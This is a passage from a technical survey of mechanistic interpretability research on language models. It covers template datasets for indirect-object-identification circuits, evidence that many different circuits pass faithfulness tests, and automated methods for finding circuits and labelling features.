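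Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning late because it is demanding and other skills reduce the training loss more easily. Ordinary training also weakens the incentive to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake does not affect the words that follow.

The table compares the patterns in GPT-2 with the evidence from larger models, including studies that did not use attribution graphs.

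| Pattern | Evidence in GPT-2 | Evidence in larger models | Confidence that it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Heads pass the random-token test and supply positions in IOI | Kamath and colleagues stopped the copying of "Sally" in Haiku by altering keys | High |
| Movers | Name movers copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence | Heads copy the chosen letter in Chinchilla and Haiku | High for copying, moderate for how they select the source |
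| Inhibition through attention | S-inhibition heads steer the name movers | The same connection in Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters; Haiku's graphs cannot show it | Moderate |
| Suppression of a likely word | Head 10.7 lowers words already in the text | Weaker copy suppression in Llama-2; Haiku features that lower "Austin", without a reported intervention | Moderate that it occurs, low that the mechanism is the same |
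| Self-repair | Backup name movers replace ablated ones | Hydra effect in Chinchilla; indirect signs in Haiku's induction heads | High that it occurs, low for dedicated backups |
| Parallel routes | Two routes supply the position of the repeated name | A two-step route and a shortcut to "Austin" in Haiku and Gemma-2-2B | High |
| A default that known facts switch off | None | "Can't answer" features in Haiku, with interventions in both directions | Not a GPT-2 pattern; moderate for Haiku |
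| Planning a later word | None | Rhymes in Haiku; "an" before "accountant" in Qwen-3 14B | Not a GPT-2 pattern; high over one or two words, moderate over a line |

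## What datasets built from sentence templates hide

Most of the GPT-2 evidence for movers, suppression and backups comes from *template datasets*, sets of prompts made by filling names, objects or numbers into a few fixed sentence patterns. Templates make the experiments practical, but a circuit found with them may reflect the sentence patterns more than the task.

### Why researchers use templates

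In activation patching, researchers can copy a head's output at the final "to" of one sentence into the final "to" of another only if both sentences have the same number of tokens in the same arrangement. A template guarantees this if every name and object is a single token.

Averaging a head's output by position also requires sentences whose tokens line up. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the IOI experiment and averaged each head's output at each position over 128 sentences from the same template. In ordinary text, the twelfth token might be a noun in one sentence and a comma in the next, so the average at that position would mean little.

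The logit difference also requires one right token and at least one specific wrong one, which limits the models researchers can study. Zhang and colleagues could test subtraction only in Llama 3.1 8B, because Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 split numbers into digits.

Researchers usually average each connection's score over all the prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. Rai, Geva and Yao point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) that this assumes the model processes every prompt in the same way. The procedure does not test this assumption, and it returns a single circuit even if the model uses several.

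### When both names are repeated

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the IOI circuit on sentences where its algorithm, which discards the repeated name, should fail. The *DoubleIO* prompts insert "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so both names occur twice. The *TripleIO* prompts also insert "Mary sat on a bench", so the right answer occurs more often than the wrong one.

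GPT-2 small still preferred the right name on DoubleIO, with odds of about 8 to 1. The original 26-head circuit did even better, although the algorithm it supposedly carries out gives no answer. The table shows average logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
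| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit's success comes from the way researchers test circuits. They keep each head's output only at the positions where it mattered in ordinary IOI sentences and replace everything else with averages. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, the position they keep is the second "John". On a DoubleIO prompt, this has the following effects:

1. In the whole model, duplicate-token heads respond to the second "John" and also to the second "Mary".
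2. In the circuit, averages replace their response to the second "Mary", so later heads receive no signal that "Mary" is repeated.
3. The S-inhibition heads therefore direct the name movers away from "John" only.

The test itself singles out the wrong name, an effect Nainani and colleagues call *S2 Hacking*, after the usual label for the second mention of the subject. It is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6, which divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the whole model but attends more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

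To find out how the model itself handles these prompts, the researchers restored some of the missing connections. For DoubleIO, they added ten connections that carry information from the second "Mary" to the three duplicate-token heads and the two previous-token heads. For TripleIO, they added another ten for the third "Mary". The enlarged circuits reached 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, respectively. When the researchers repeated the path-patching search on the new prompts, the same heads had the largest effects, so the enlarged circuits use the same 26 heads.

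This is good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the heads, but it does not show that the algorithm still explains the model's answer, because the model now receives a signal to avoid both names. Nainani and colleagues could not fully explain how it chooses between them and left the rest of the mechanism to later work. They did find that the model and the enlarged DoubleIO circuit both do better when the right name comes first in the sentence, and that previous-token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first.

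### One circuit for each prompt

The order of the names also matters in ordinary IOI sentences. IOI datasets normally mix the two orders, "Mary and John … John" (called ABBA) and "John and Mary … John" (BABA), and researchers look for one circuit that covers both. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. The prompts used 15 wordings in each order.

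Their method, ACC++, needs no corrupted prompt and no averaging over a dataset. It starts from the components that directly raise the right name's score and works backwards:

1. Take a head that attends to a particular token, and split its query-key matrix into separate directions.
2. List how much each earlier component contributes along each direction. Each combination of a component and a direction is a possible *signal*.
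3. Remove the most influential signals one at a time until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the ones that caused the head to attend there.
4. Repeat the process for any attention heads that sent those signals.

The researchers then grouped the circuits by the connections and directions they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia 160M, they formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording. Both models received the same kind of IOI sentence, so researchers cannot tell in advance which feature of a template will matter to a given model.

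GPT-2 small uses name mover 9.9 in both groups, but very different signals direct the head's attention. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the model relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

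The grouping is firmer evidence than these descriptions, which one language model wrote and another judged. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that picked out relevant text reliably better than chance. ACC++ also doesn't trace what led an MLP block to send a signal, so it may miss the causes of some differences between the groups.

Franco and colleagues repeated the analysis on IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Two English sentences with different name orders could therefore have less similar circuits than an English and a French sentence with the same order.

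### A faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even when its dataset mixes different kinds of prompts. Rai and colleagues showed this by combining tasks. They used IOI, two-number addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and *entity binding* (reading which object is in which box, then naming the contents of one box).

For each pair of tasks, they ran EAP-IG on prompts from one task, from the other, and from an equal mixture. Every circuit contained the top 5% of the model's connections. These are the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

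| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit doesn't work for entity binding, nor the entity-binding circuit for addition, so the model handles the two tasks in largely different ways. Yet the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks is as good as the addition circuit on addition and better than the entity-binding circuit on entity binding. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither, so it is essentially a combination of the two mechanisms. A researcher who saw only its high scores could mistake it for a single mechanism.

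The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG, and for seven of nine with ordinary edge attribution patching. In one of the two exceptions, each single-task circuit already worked to some extent on the other's task. In the other, the circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so mixing tasks can also hide a mechanism by producing a circuit that leaves it out.

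### Variants of one task

Researchers are unlikely to knowingly mix addition with entity binding in a circuit study, but the prompts for a single task could also be a mixture. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the number of people in an IOI sentence, the phrasing of a sum, or whether the boxes had letters or colours. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on other variants of the same task.

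A transfer from one variant to another counted as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the second variant's own circuit by more than the amount expected from random variation in the test prompts. Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
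| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. They include a change from names to labels such as "Person X". A one-way transfer could just mean that one circuit contains the other. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two numbers didn't work for three. Some failures may also occur because the circuits have a fixed size, so a useful connection can fall just below the 5% cut-off.

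Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals are weak evidence of how common the problem is across tasks. Sequence completion transferred every time, which suggests that the induction circuit depends less on the template than the IOI circuit does.

The largest reported drop in faithfulness was for Qwen on lists of eight boxes. A circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for boxes further apart in the list also shared fewer connections. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models mix several retrieval signals, whose importance depends on the position in the list. A dataset that asked about every position equally would average over these differences.

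Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They score every connection separately for each prompt and keep the connections that make up 99% of the total score. They then use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar sets of connections, and run the usual search on each group.

When the researchers mixed prompts from different tasks, the algorithm put prompts from only one task in each group, even though it had no task labels. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction. Four of these pairs produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random grouping showed a boundary in only two pairs.

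For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than chance. The researchers also had to set the number of groups for variants of one task, because the automatic method produced too many. They treat the groups as hypotheses, which is reasonable because the method relies on the same attribution scores as the circuit search, and any errors in those scores would affect both.

### Errors that the circuit does not reproduce

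A circuit that explains how a model does a task should also reproduce the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100,000 IOI prompts, scoring only the choice between the two names. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of them. The researchers measured how often a circuit made the same choice as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

The manual IOI circuit, tested with average ablation, had a faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Since there were only two names to choose from, it answered correctly on about 85% of the prompts the model got wrong. Average scores hide this because the model's errors are so rare that a circuit could reproduce none of them and still agree with the model on 99% of prompts.

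Three circuits from automated searches reproduced 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors under the same ablation, even though the searches were designed to match the model's full output rather than the right answer. The result also depends on the type of ablation. When the researchers replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, the manual circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its faithfulness fell to 0.644.

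Zhang and colleagues considered two simpler explanations:

- **Errors are rare in the data used to find circuits.** This can't be the whole reason. On a set of difficult science questions, 38.4% of the prompts used for the search were ones that Gemma 2 2B got wrong. A circuit with 1% of the connections still preserved 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.
- **Errors are close calls.** A small change could reverse them, so any simplified circuit would often miss them. The researchers matched errors with right answers that were equally close calls. This removed much of the gap on some of the science questions, but the manual IOI circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors.

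They then searched for the missing parts of the IOI circuit among 3,574 possible additions, each of which was one head's output at one position. At each step, they used gradients to select promising additions, tested these exactly, and kept the ones that reproduced more errors without losing many right answers. The search ended with 63 additions.

On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the additions raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on right answers fell slightly, from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, and shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced 20%. The improvement therefore depends on which outputs the researchers restored.

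Much of the missing computation concerns the object in the sentence. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small chooses "Courtney". The restored heads carry information about "bone" that changes the output of the S-inhibition heads, and the name movers then attend more to "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues tested this account on the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced:

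- They copied only the changed S-inhibition signal into the queries of the original circuit's name movers, including the backup and negative ones. The circuit then made the model's mistake on 120 of the prompts.
- They replaced the restored heads' information about the object with information about "snack". This produced the right answer on 107 prompts.
- They made the same replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed. Of those 107 corrections, 68 disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads.

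In a second mechanism, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the right name, which makes the name movers less likely to retrieve it. Copying the changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

This better account requires a much larger circuit. The original has 26 heads, each at one position, and the 63 additions more than triple that number. On another set of 5,200 prompts, the additions also lowered agreement on right answers by 0.85 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.5 points the researchers had intended to allow. Nobody has shown that the same approach works for other circuits, and a circuit that reproduces the model's error may not reach it in the same way.

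The object word can affect how often a model fails, even though the template's objects are meant to be interchangeable. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* tested GPT-2 small on only 300 IOI prompts and found that it failed on 93.3% of prompts with the object "the keys", compared with 7.5% for the other seven objects. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% across five random samples of prompts. These rates are not comparable with the error rate that Zhang and colleagues found, because this study counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. The cause is unknown, since removing the feature most strongly associated with failure did not help.

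### Whether a narrow dataset is a problem

Defenders of template datasets can reply that a narrow dataset is a reasonable first step if the claim is equally narrow. Nainani and colleagues partly agree, noting that there is no prior reason to expect a circuit to work beyond the prompts used to find it. DoubleIO would not refute a study that claimed only to explain IOI sentences with one repeated name. Templates also let researchers identify the cause of a failure. Nainani and colleagues could trace S2 Hacking because they had changed only one thing about the sentences.

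This reply works better against failures to transfer to new variants than against problems inside the original dataset. The standard IOI prompts already include both name orders, the object words and cases the model gets wrong, so the claim has to be narrowed further, to the claim that these heads are enough, on average, to produce the answer where the model is right.

Several claims in the literature went further than this:

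- **The IOI algorithm.** "Discard the repeated name" sounds like a rule for any sentence with two names, but the evidence for it came from sentences in which only one name is repeated. Wang and colleagues did try prompts that repeat both names, but Nainani and colleagues note that they measured only the whole model's performance and not the circuit's.
- **Circuits named after tasks.** Rai and colleagues argue that circuit studies routinely present a circuit found on one dataset as the model's mechanism for the task. By their test, this is too broad for IOI and entity binding, where most variants did not transfer both ways.
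- **Generalisation from a few variants.** Nainani and colleagues conclude that circuits in language models may be more flexible and general than researchers had recognised. Their own evidence is one circuit in one small model, tested on two new kinds of sentence.

The studies of greater-than and arithmetic did test their circuits on other prompts, although Nainani and colleagues describe these checks as mostly qualitative.

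Even the four critical studies used templates. They showed that results change from one sentence pattern to another, but didn't measure how well any of these circuits describes the model's behaviour on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues came closer in their study of head 10.7, measuring how much of the head's effect on web text their account explained. They could do this because they studied what one head does across all text. A study of a whole task would first need a way to find examples of it in ordinary text, and would then have to work without the matched pairs and aligned positions that patching depends on.

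## Whether a behaviour has a single circuit

When researchers find a circuit that scores well on faithfulness, they often conclude that they have found the mechanism behind the behaviour. *Query Circuits* (2025), for example, contrasts sets of connections that fail to reproduce a model's behaviour with "the true underlying circuit". This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- The model has a mechanism that a set of components and connections can describe.
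- The search method finds that mechanism, and not another set of parts that also gives the right answers.
- No substantially different circuit does equally well.

Some variants of IOI do use different mechanisms, but the assumptions can fail even when the behaviour and the prompts stay the same.

### Every possible circuit in a toy network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the third assumption by training networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation instead of relying on an imperfect search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

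The researchers first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found many different subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. For a single subnetwork, they also found several ways to match its neurons to logic gates, all consistent with the neurons' activations.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for it. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same outputs through different intermediate values. To test an algorithm, the researchers changed one of its intermediate values, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output. Both algorithms they tried passed this test perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

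A perfect score on the standard tests therefore does not guarantee that an explanation is unique. The experiment does not show how often this happens in language models, which are far larger and learn many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so.

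### The same task with rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between circuits in language models indicate different mechanisms. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model then had to predict the target word, as an induction head would.

The researchers drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, so the words were about equally common in the models' training data. In a control condition, they sampled words according to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

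The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, those for the rarest band kept 3.2% of the connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. Two circuits from the same band also shared 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. This difference in overlap was small but statistically reliable in every model.

Their performance did not show the same specialisation:

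- In the largest model, circuits had an average accuracy of 0.88 on their own condition and 0.86 on the others.
- In all models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- Connections found in only one condition gave no right answers on their own. At most 2% of them appeared in all three runs.
- In the same models, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the final token with that from a prompt in another band. The model gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from one band.

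The last result is the most convincing because it does not depend on a circuit search. The first result is asymmetric, which its averages do not show. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-band circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the common-band circuits. Their explanation is plausible because, in a second task that required matching a verb to its subject, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and circuits for common words transferred better in four of the five models.

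The shared core consists of connections found in most of the circuits, not necessarily in all of them. In the largest model, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy.

### Source-level and edge-level tests

How well a circuit seems to work depends on what the test leaves intact. Suppose a circuit contains a connection from head A to head B, but not from A to head C. An *edge-level* test sends A's ordinary output only to B, while C gets A's output from the corrupted prompt. A *source-level* test sends A's ordinary output everywhere, including to C, even though the search discarded that connection.

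Accuracy can be much higher when measured at source level than at edge level. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level. The increase was smallest, at 0.22, in the 70-million-parameter model. The circuit tested was deliberately incomplete, so these figures do not mean that every published score is inflated by as much.

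Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level tests as the main measure and report that most circuit studies use the more permissive source-level tests. A source-level test is still reasonable for the claim that a set of heads is sufficient, but it cannot support a claim about how those heads are connected, because two circuits with the same heads and different wiring get the same score.

### A case with two known mechanisms

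To test whether their method could detect a difference between mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue token, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads in the later layers damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers damaged the memorised answers but not the copying. The researchers then ran their usual circuit search on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%. The parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

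The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms in a small model trained to have them. It could still miss differences in a language model, whose mechanisms may be less cleanly divided between attention and MLP blocks.

### Two nearly separate circuits for IOI

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits in GPT-2 small. Their method uses gradients to learn which connections to keep and sets the others to zero. After finding one IOI circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

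| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Twenty circuits found with the penalty had 11 connections in common, and twenty found without it had 20 in common. The researchers found similar pairs for docstrings and for several tests of grammar.

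Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads. The table's last row makes this doubtful. Removing circuit A leaves all but 96 of circuit B's connections in place, yet the model then chooses between the two names no better than chance. Circuit B can therefore do the task alone, but not within the full model when A is removed. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or the rest of the model may interfere. The experiment shows that two almost entirely different circuits can pass the usual tests, but not that GPT-2 small has two independent ways of doing IOI.

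The researchers also prove by counting that if each part of a model adds a fixed amount to the logits, two different sets of parts can have nearly the same total effect. They count 156 parts in GPT-2 small, which allow about 6 × 10⁴⁵ sets of 78. Suppose, for illustration, that each prompt gives one number with ten distinguishable values. With 45 prompts there are 10⁴⁵ possible results, so at least two sets must give the same result. With 46 prompts there are more possible results than sets, so a match is no longer guaranteed.

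The guarantee therefore weakens as the dataset grows. Guaranteeing that the matching sets also have little overlap requires even more candidates. The proof ignores normalisation and assumes that a circuit's logits stay close to the full model's, which is much of what faithfulness means, so the experiments are better evidence.

### A three-connection circuit

Chen and colleagues compared the connections shared by many circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and found a circuit with only three connections. These run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, the circuit chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

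Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model. Its success here most likely comes from a shortcut. Without its usual queries and keys, the head probably attends equally to every position and lowers the score of every word in the text. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, "John" loses more. If so, the circuit should fail when both names appear twice, although GPT-2 small usually chooses the right name on such prompts.

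Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain, because the three form a single chain, which removing any one of them already breaks. When the researchers barred the search from using all three, it found no good circuit for the usual mixture of name orders, but it found one for each order separately.

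### What this means for the IOI account

If many circuits pass the same tests, a list of heads may be only one of many valid lists. Circuits A and B contain 68% and 73% of the model's components. They overlap by 64%, only modestly more than the roughly 54% expected from random selections of the same sizes.

Even if a behaviour has several valid circuits, a description of what the heads do could still be correct if it held in all of them. The account of IOI does not meet this condition, because it depends on name movers and the three-connection circuit scores well without any.

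The description still fits the intact model better than the shortcut does, because patching the S-inhibition heads in that model changes where the name movers attend. Such interventions can distinguish the description from the shortcut, but faithfulness scores cannot.

It is not known whether circuits A and B both follow the description. Chen and colleagues compared the circuits' connections, accuracy and layers, but not what their heads do. Patching the S-inhibition heads inside each circuit would test this directly.

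The induction motif is more consistent. In the copying study, all five conditions shared 85% to 100% of the mechanism formed by previous-token and induction heads. The connections found in only one condition came disproportionately from attention sinks and heads that spread their attention widely. Researchers could therefore identify the motif correctly from any of these circuits, even though the full lists of connections differed.

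However, a component can keep the same role when its inputs differ. For example, different signals direct name mover 9.9 in the two name orders.

### Explaining the variety

Critics of these results can argue that the variety comes from the search methods or the units of analysis, and not from the model. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Source of the variety | What researchers should find |
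|---|---|
| Noisy search | Repeated searches disagree, and combining them gives a more stable circuit |
| A loose definition of the behaviour | Circuits overlap more when they must match the model's full output |
| Coarse units | Circuits overlap more when the units are features or single token positions |
| Several pathways in the model | Removing either pathway does little damage, and removing both does a lot |

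There is good evidence that the search for circuits is noisy. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC checks the heads within each layer. The resulting IOI circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in every run, while 608 appeared in at least one. Bayat Makou and colleagues raised accuracy by about five points by taking a majority vote over repeated runs.

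Some searches are too inaccurate to show whether a behaviour has a single circuit. Rai and colleagues used ordinary edge attribution patching to find circuits for several kinds of IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, and the circuits' faithfulness on the prompts used to find them ranged from −0.85 to 0.40. Differences between circuits that do not work are not evidence of several mechanisms, especially as attribution methods often disagree with one another. But inaccurate searches cannot explain the differences between the two circuits that scored 100%.

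Some of the remaining difference between circuits comes from defining the behaviour loosely. Circuits scored only on choosing between two names can use shortcuts. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with another method, *Edge Pruning*. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. This minimum overlap rose to 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A further test would be whether circuits reproduce the model's errors, which the original IOI circuit largely fails to do.

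Nobody has properly tested the effect of coarse units. Both studies treat a connection between two components as a single unit, although it can carry many signals at many positions. Repeating the searches with features as the units would show whether apparently different circuits carry the same information. Researchers could also test for a stable core by keeping only the connections that recur across repeated searches, much as Li and Subramani did with components across prompts. Such a core should keep working as the number of conditions it must meet rises. The copying circuits pass when they must meet three of the five conditions and fail when they must meet all five in the largest model.

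The evidence is weakest for the claim that the model itself contains several pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their results directly support two other explanations, that the search is noisy and that several small circuits can do the same job, but are only consistent with separate pathways. Testing for separate pathways would require ablating several circuits in the same model, separately and together. Self-repair complicates this test because later components may compensate for a lost pathway without being an alternative to it.

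## How much of a case study can now be automated

Chen and colleagues could find forty IOI circuits in one model because a program did the searching. A circuit case study involves five jobs, and programs do some of them much better than others:

1. Choosing a behaviour to study
2. Writing the prompts
3. Finding the parts of the model that produce the behaviour
4. Naming the role of each part
5. Testing whether the account is right

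### Finding the parts

Finding the circuit is the most automated part of a case study. Once a researcher supplies prompts and a measure, methods such as ACDC and EAP-IG return a circuit without further help. These methods were hard to compare while every paper used its own tasks and scores, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) proposed a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four tasks and five models, and has two tracks.

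Each entry in the circuit track consists of circuits of several sizes, or a score for every component. The benchmark measures faithfulness at each size and takes the area under the resulting curve (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). As a made-up example, suppose two methods both reach a faithfulness of 0.9 with 10% of the connections, but with 1%, one scores 0.8 and the other 0.2. The first has the larger area because it ranked the most important connections higher.

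In April 2025, Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods were attribution methods, such as EAP-IG, and methods that learn which connections to keep. By November 2025, researchers in the shared task had got particularly good results by combining several methods or runs and by filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. This fits the evidence that single searches are noisy.

The other track tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as an intermediate value in a calculation, in the model's activations. The benchmark changes the variable and checks whether the output changes as expected. The best method, distributed alignment search, is supervised, so a person must say in advance which variable to look for. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons.

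Most circuit searches start again for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) instead trains one agent to remove connections from a model, with faithfulness as the reward. The trained agent found faithful circuits for twelve training behaviours and for others it had not trained on, without a new search.

A high score on the circuit track shows only that a method finds small circuits that work. An almost entirely different circuit might score just as well, and when the prompts are mixed, the method can still merge two mechanisms into one circuit.

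### Naming the roles of features

An attribution graph for a short prompt can contain hundreds of features, and sorting them into labelled groups can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this job to a language model, GPT-5 mini, using graphs from Gemma-2-2B:

1. The language model describes each feature, based on five texts that activate it strongly and the tokens that it most promotes and suppresses.
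2. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant.
3. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50.
4. It merges, renames or drops groups.

This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

Patel and colleagues tried the method on 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", half about US states and half about countries. In 97 cases it produced a group for the intermediate place, such as Texas. In two of the other cases it missed the relevant features, and in the last the pruned graph contained none. Switching these groups off lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling their activation raised it. The result is strong for this task, but the language model's instructions were to prefer specific place names to general labels, which is what the task needs.

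To judge labels on other prompts, the researchers gave a language model the description of a group and set it two tests. In *feature detection*, it had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In *text detection*, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features. They used 15 graphs that people had already labelled by hand:

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
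|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The lead in feature detection probably overstates how good the automatic groups are. The pipeline forms its groups by comparing written descriptions of features, and in the test a language model matches the same kind of descriptions. The wrong options also come from ungrouped features, so a pipeline that groups nearly every relevant feature leaves only irrelevant ones, which are easy to rule out.

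Patel and colleagues tested the scores on about 200 addition problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining a rough estimate with a table of last digits. Useful labels for Gemma might reveal something similar, but most groups had names such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens". Only 12 of 1,885 groups had a label that described a step in the calculation. Yet on a sample of 20 of the graphs for these problems, the labels still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. The tests therefore measure whether the members of a group belong together, not whether the label explains what the model does.

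### Judging labels by their effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units by what they do on the prompts under study. For each unit, their program calculates how much every input word contributed to its activation, and how much the unit contributed to each of the likeliest next tokens. It then compares two units on both counts:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the similarity of their inputs and b the similarity of their effects on the output, with negative values set to zero. Two units that respond to the same words (a = 0.9) but have almost unrelated effects (b = 0.1) score 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. Two that push the answer in opposite directions score zero, which keeps units that support an answer apart from those that oppose it. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

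One language model then writes a label for each group, and another uses only that label to predict the group's inputs and effects. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas prompt, labels from language models averaged 0.774 for inputs, compared with 0.779 for an expert's labels. For effects on the output, the language models' labels averaged 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. The language models' figures are for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score, so the comparison favours them.

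The researchers also checked their groups by changing activations. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. They then studied a prompt to which the model sometimes replies with dangerous medical advice. It did so in 28% of answers when unaltered. The table gives the figures after they switched off or doubled five of the groups:

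| Automatic label | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
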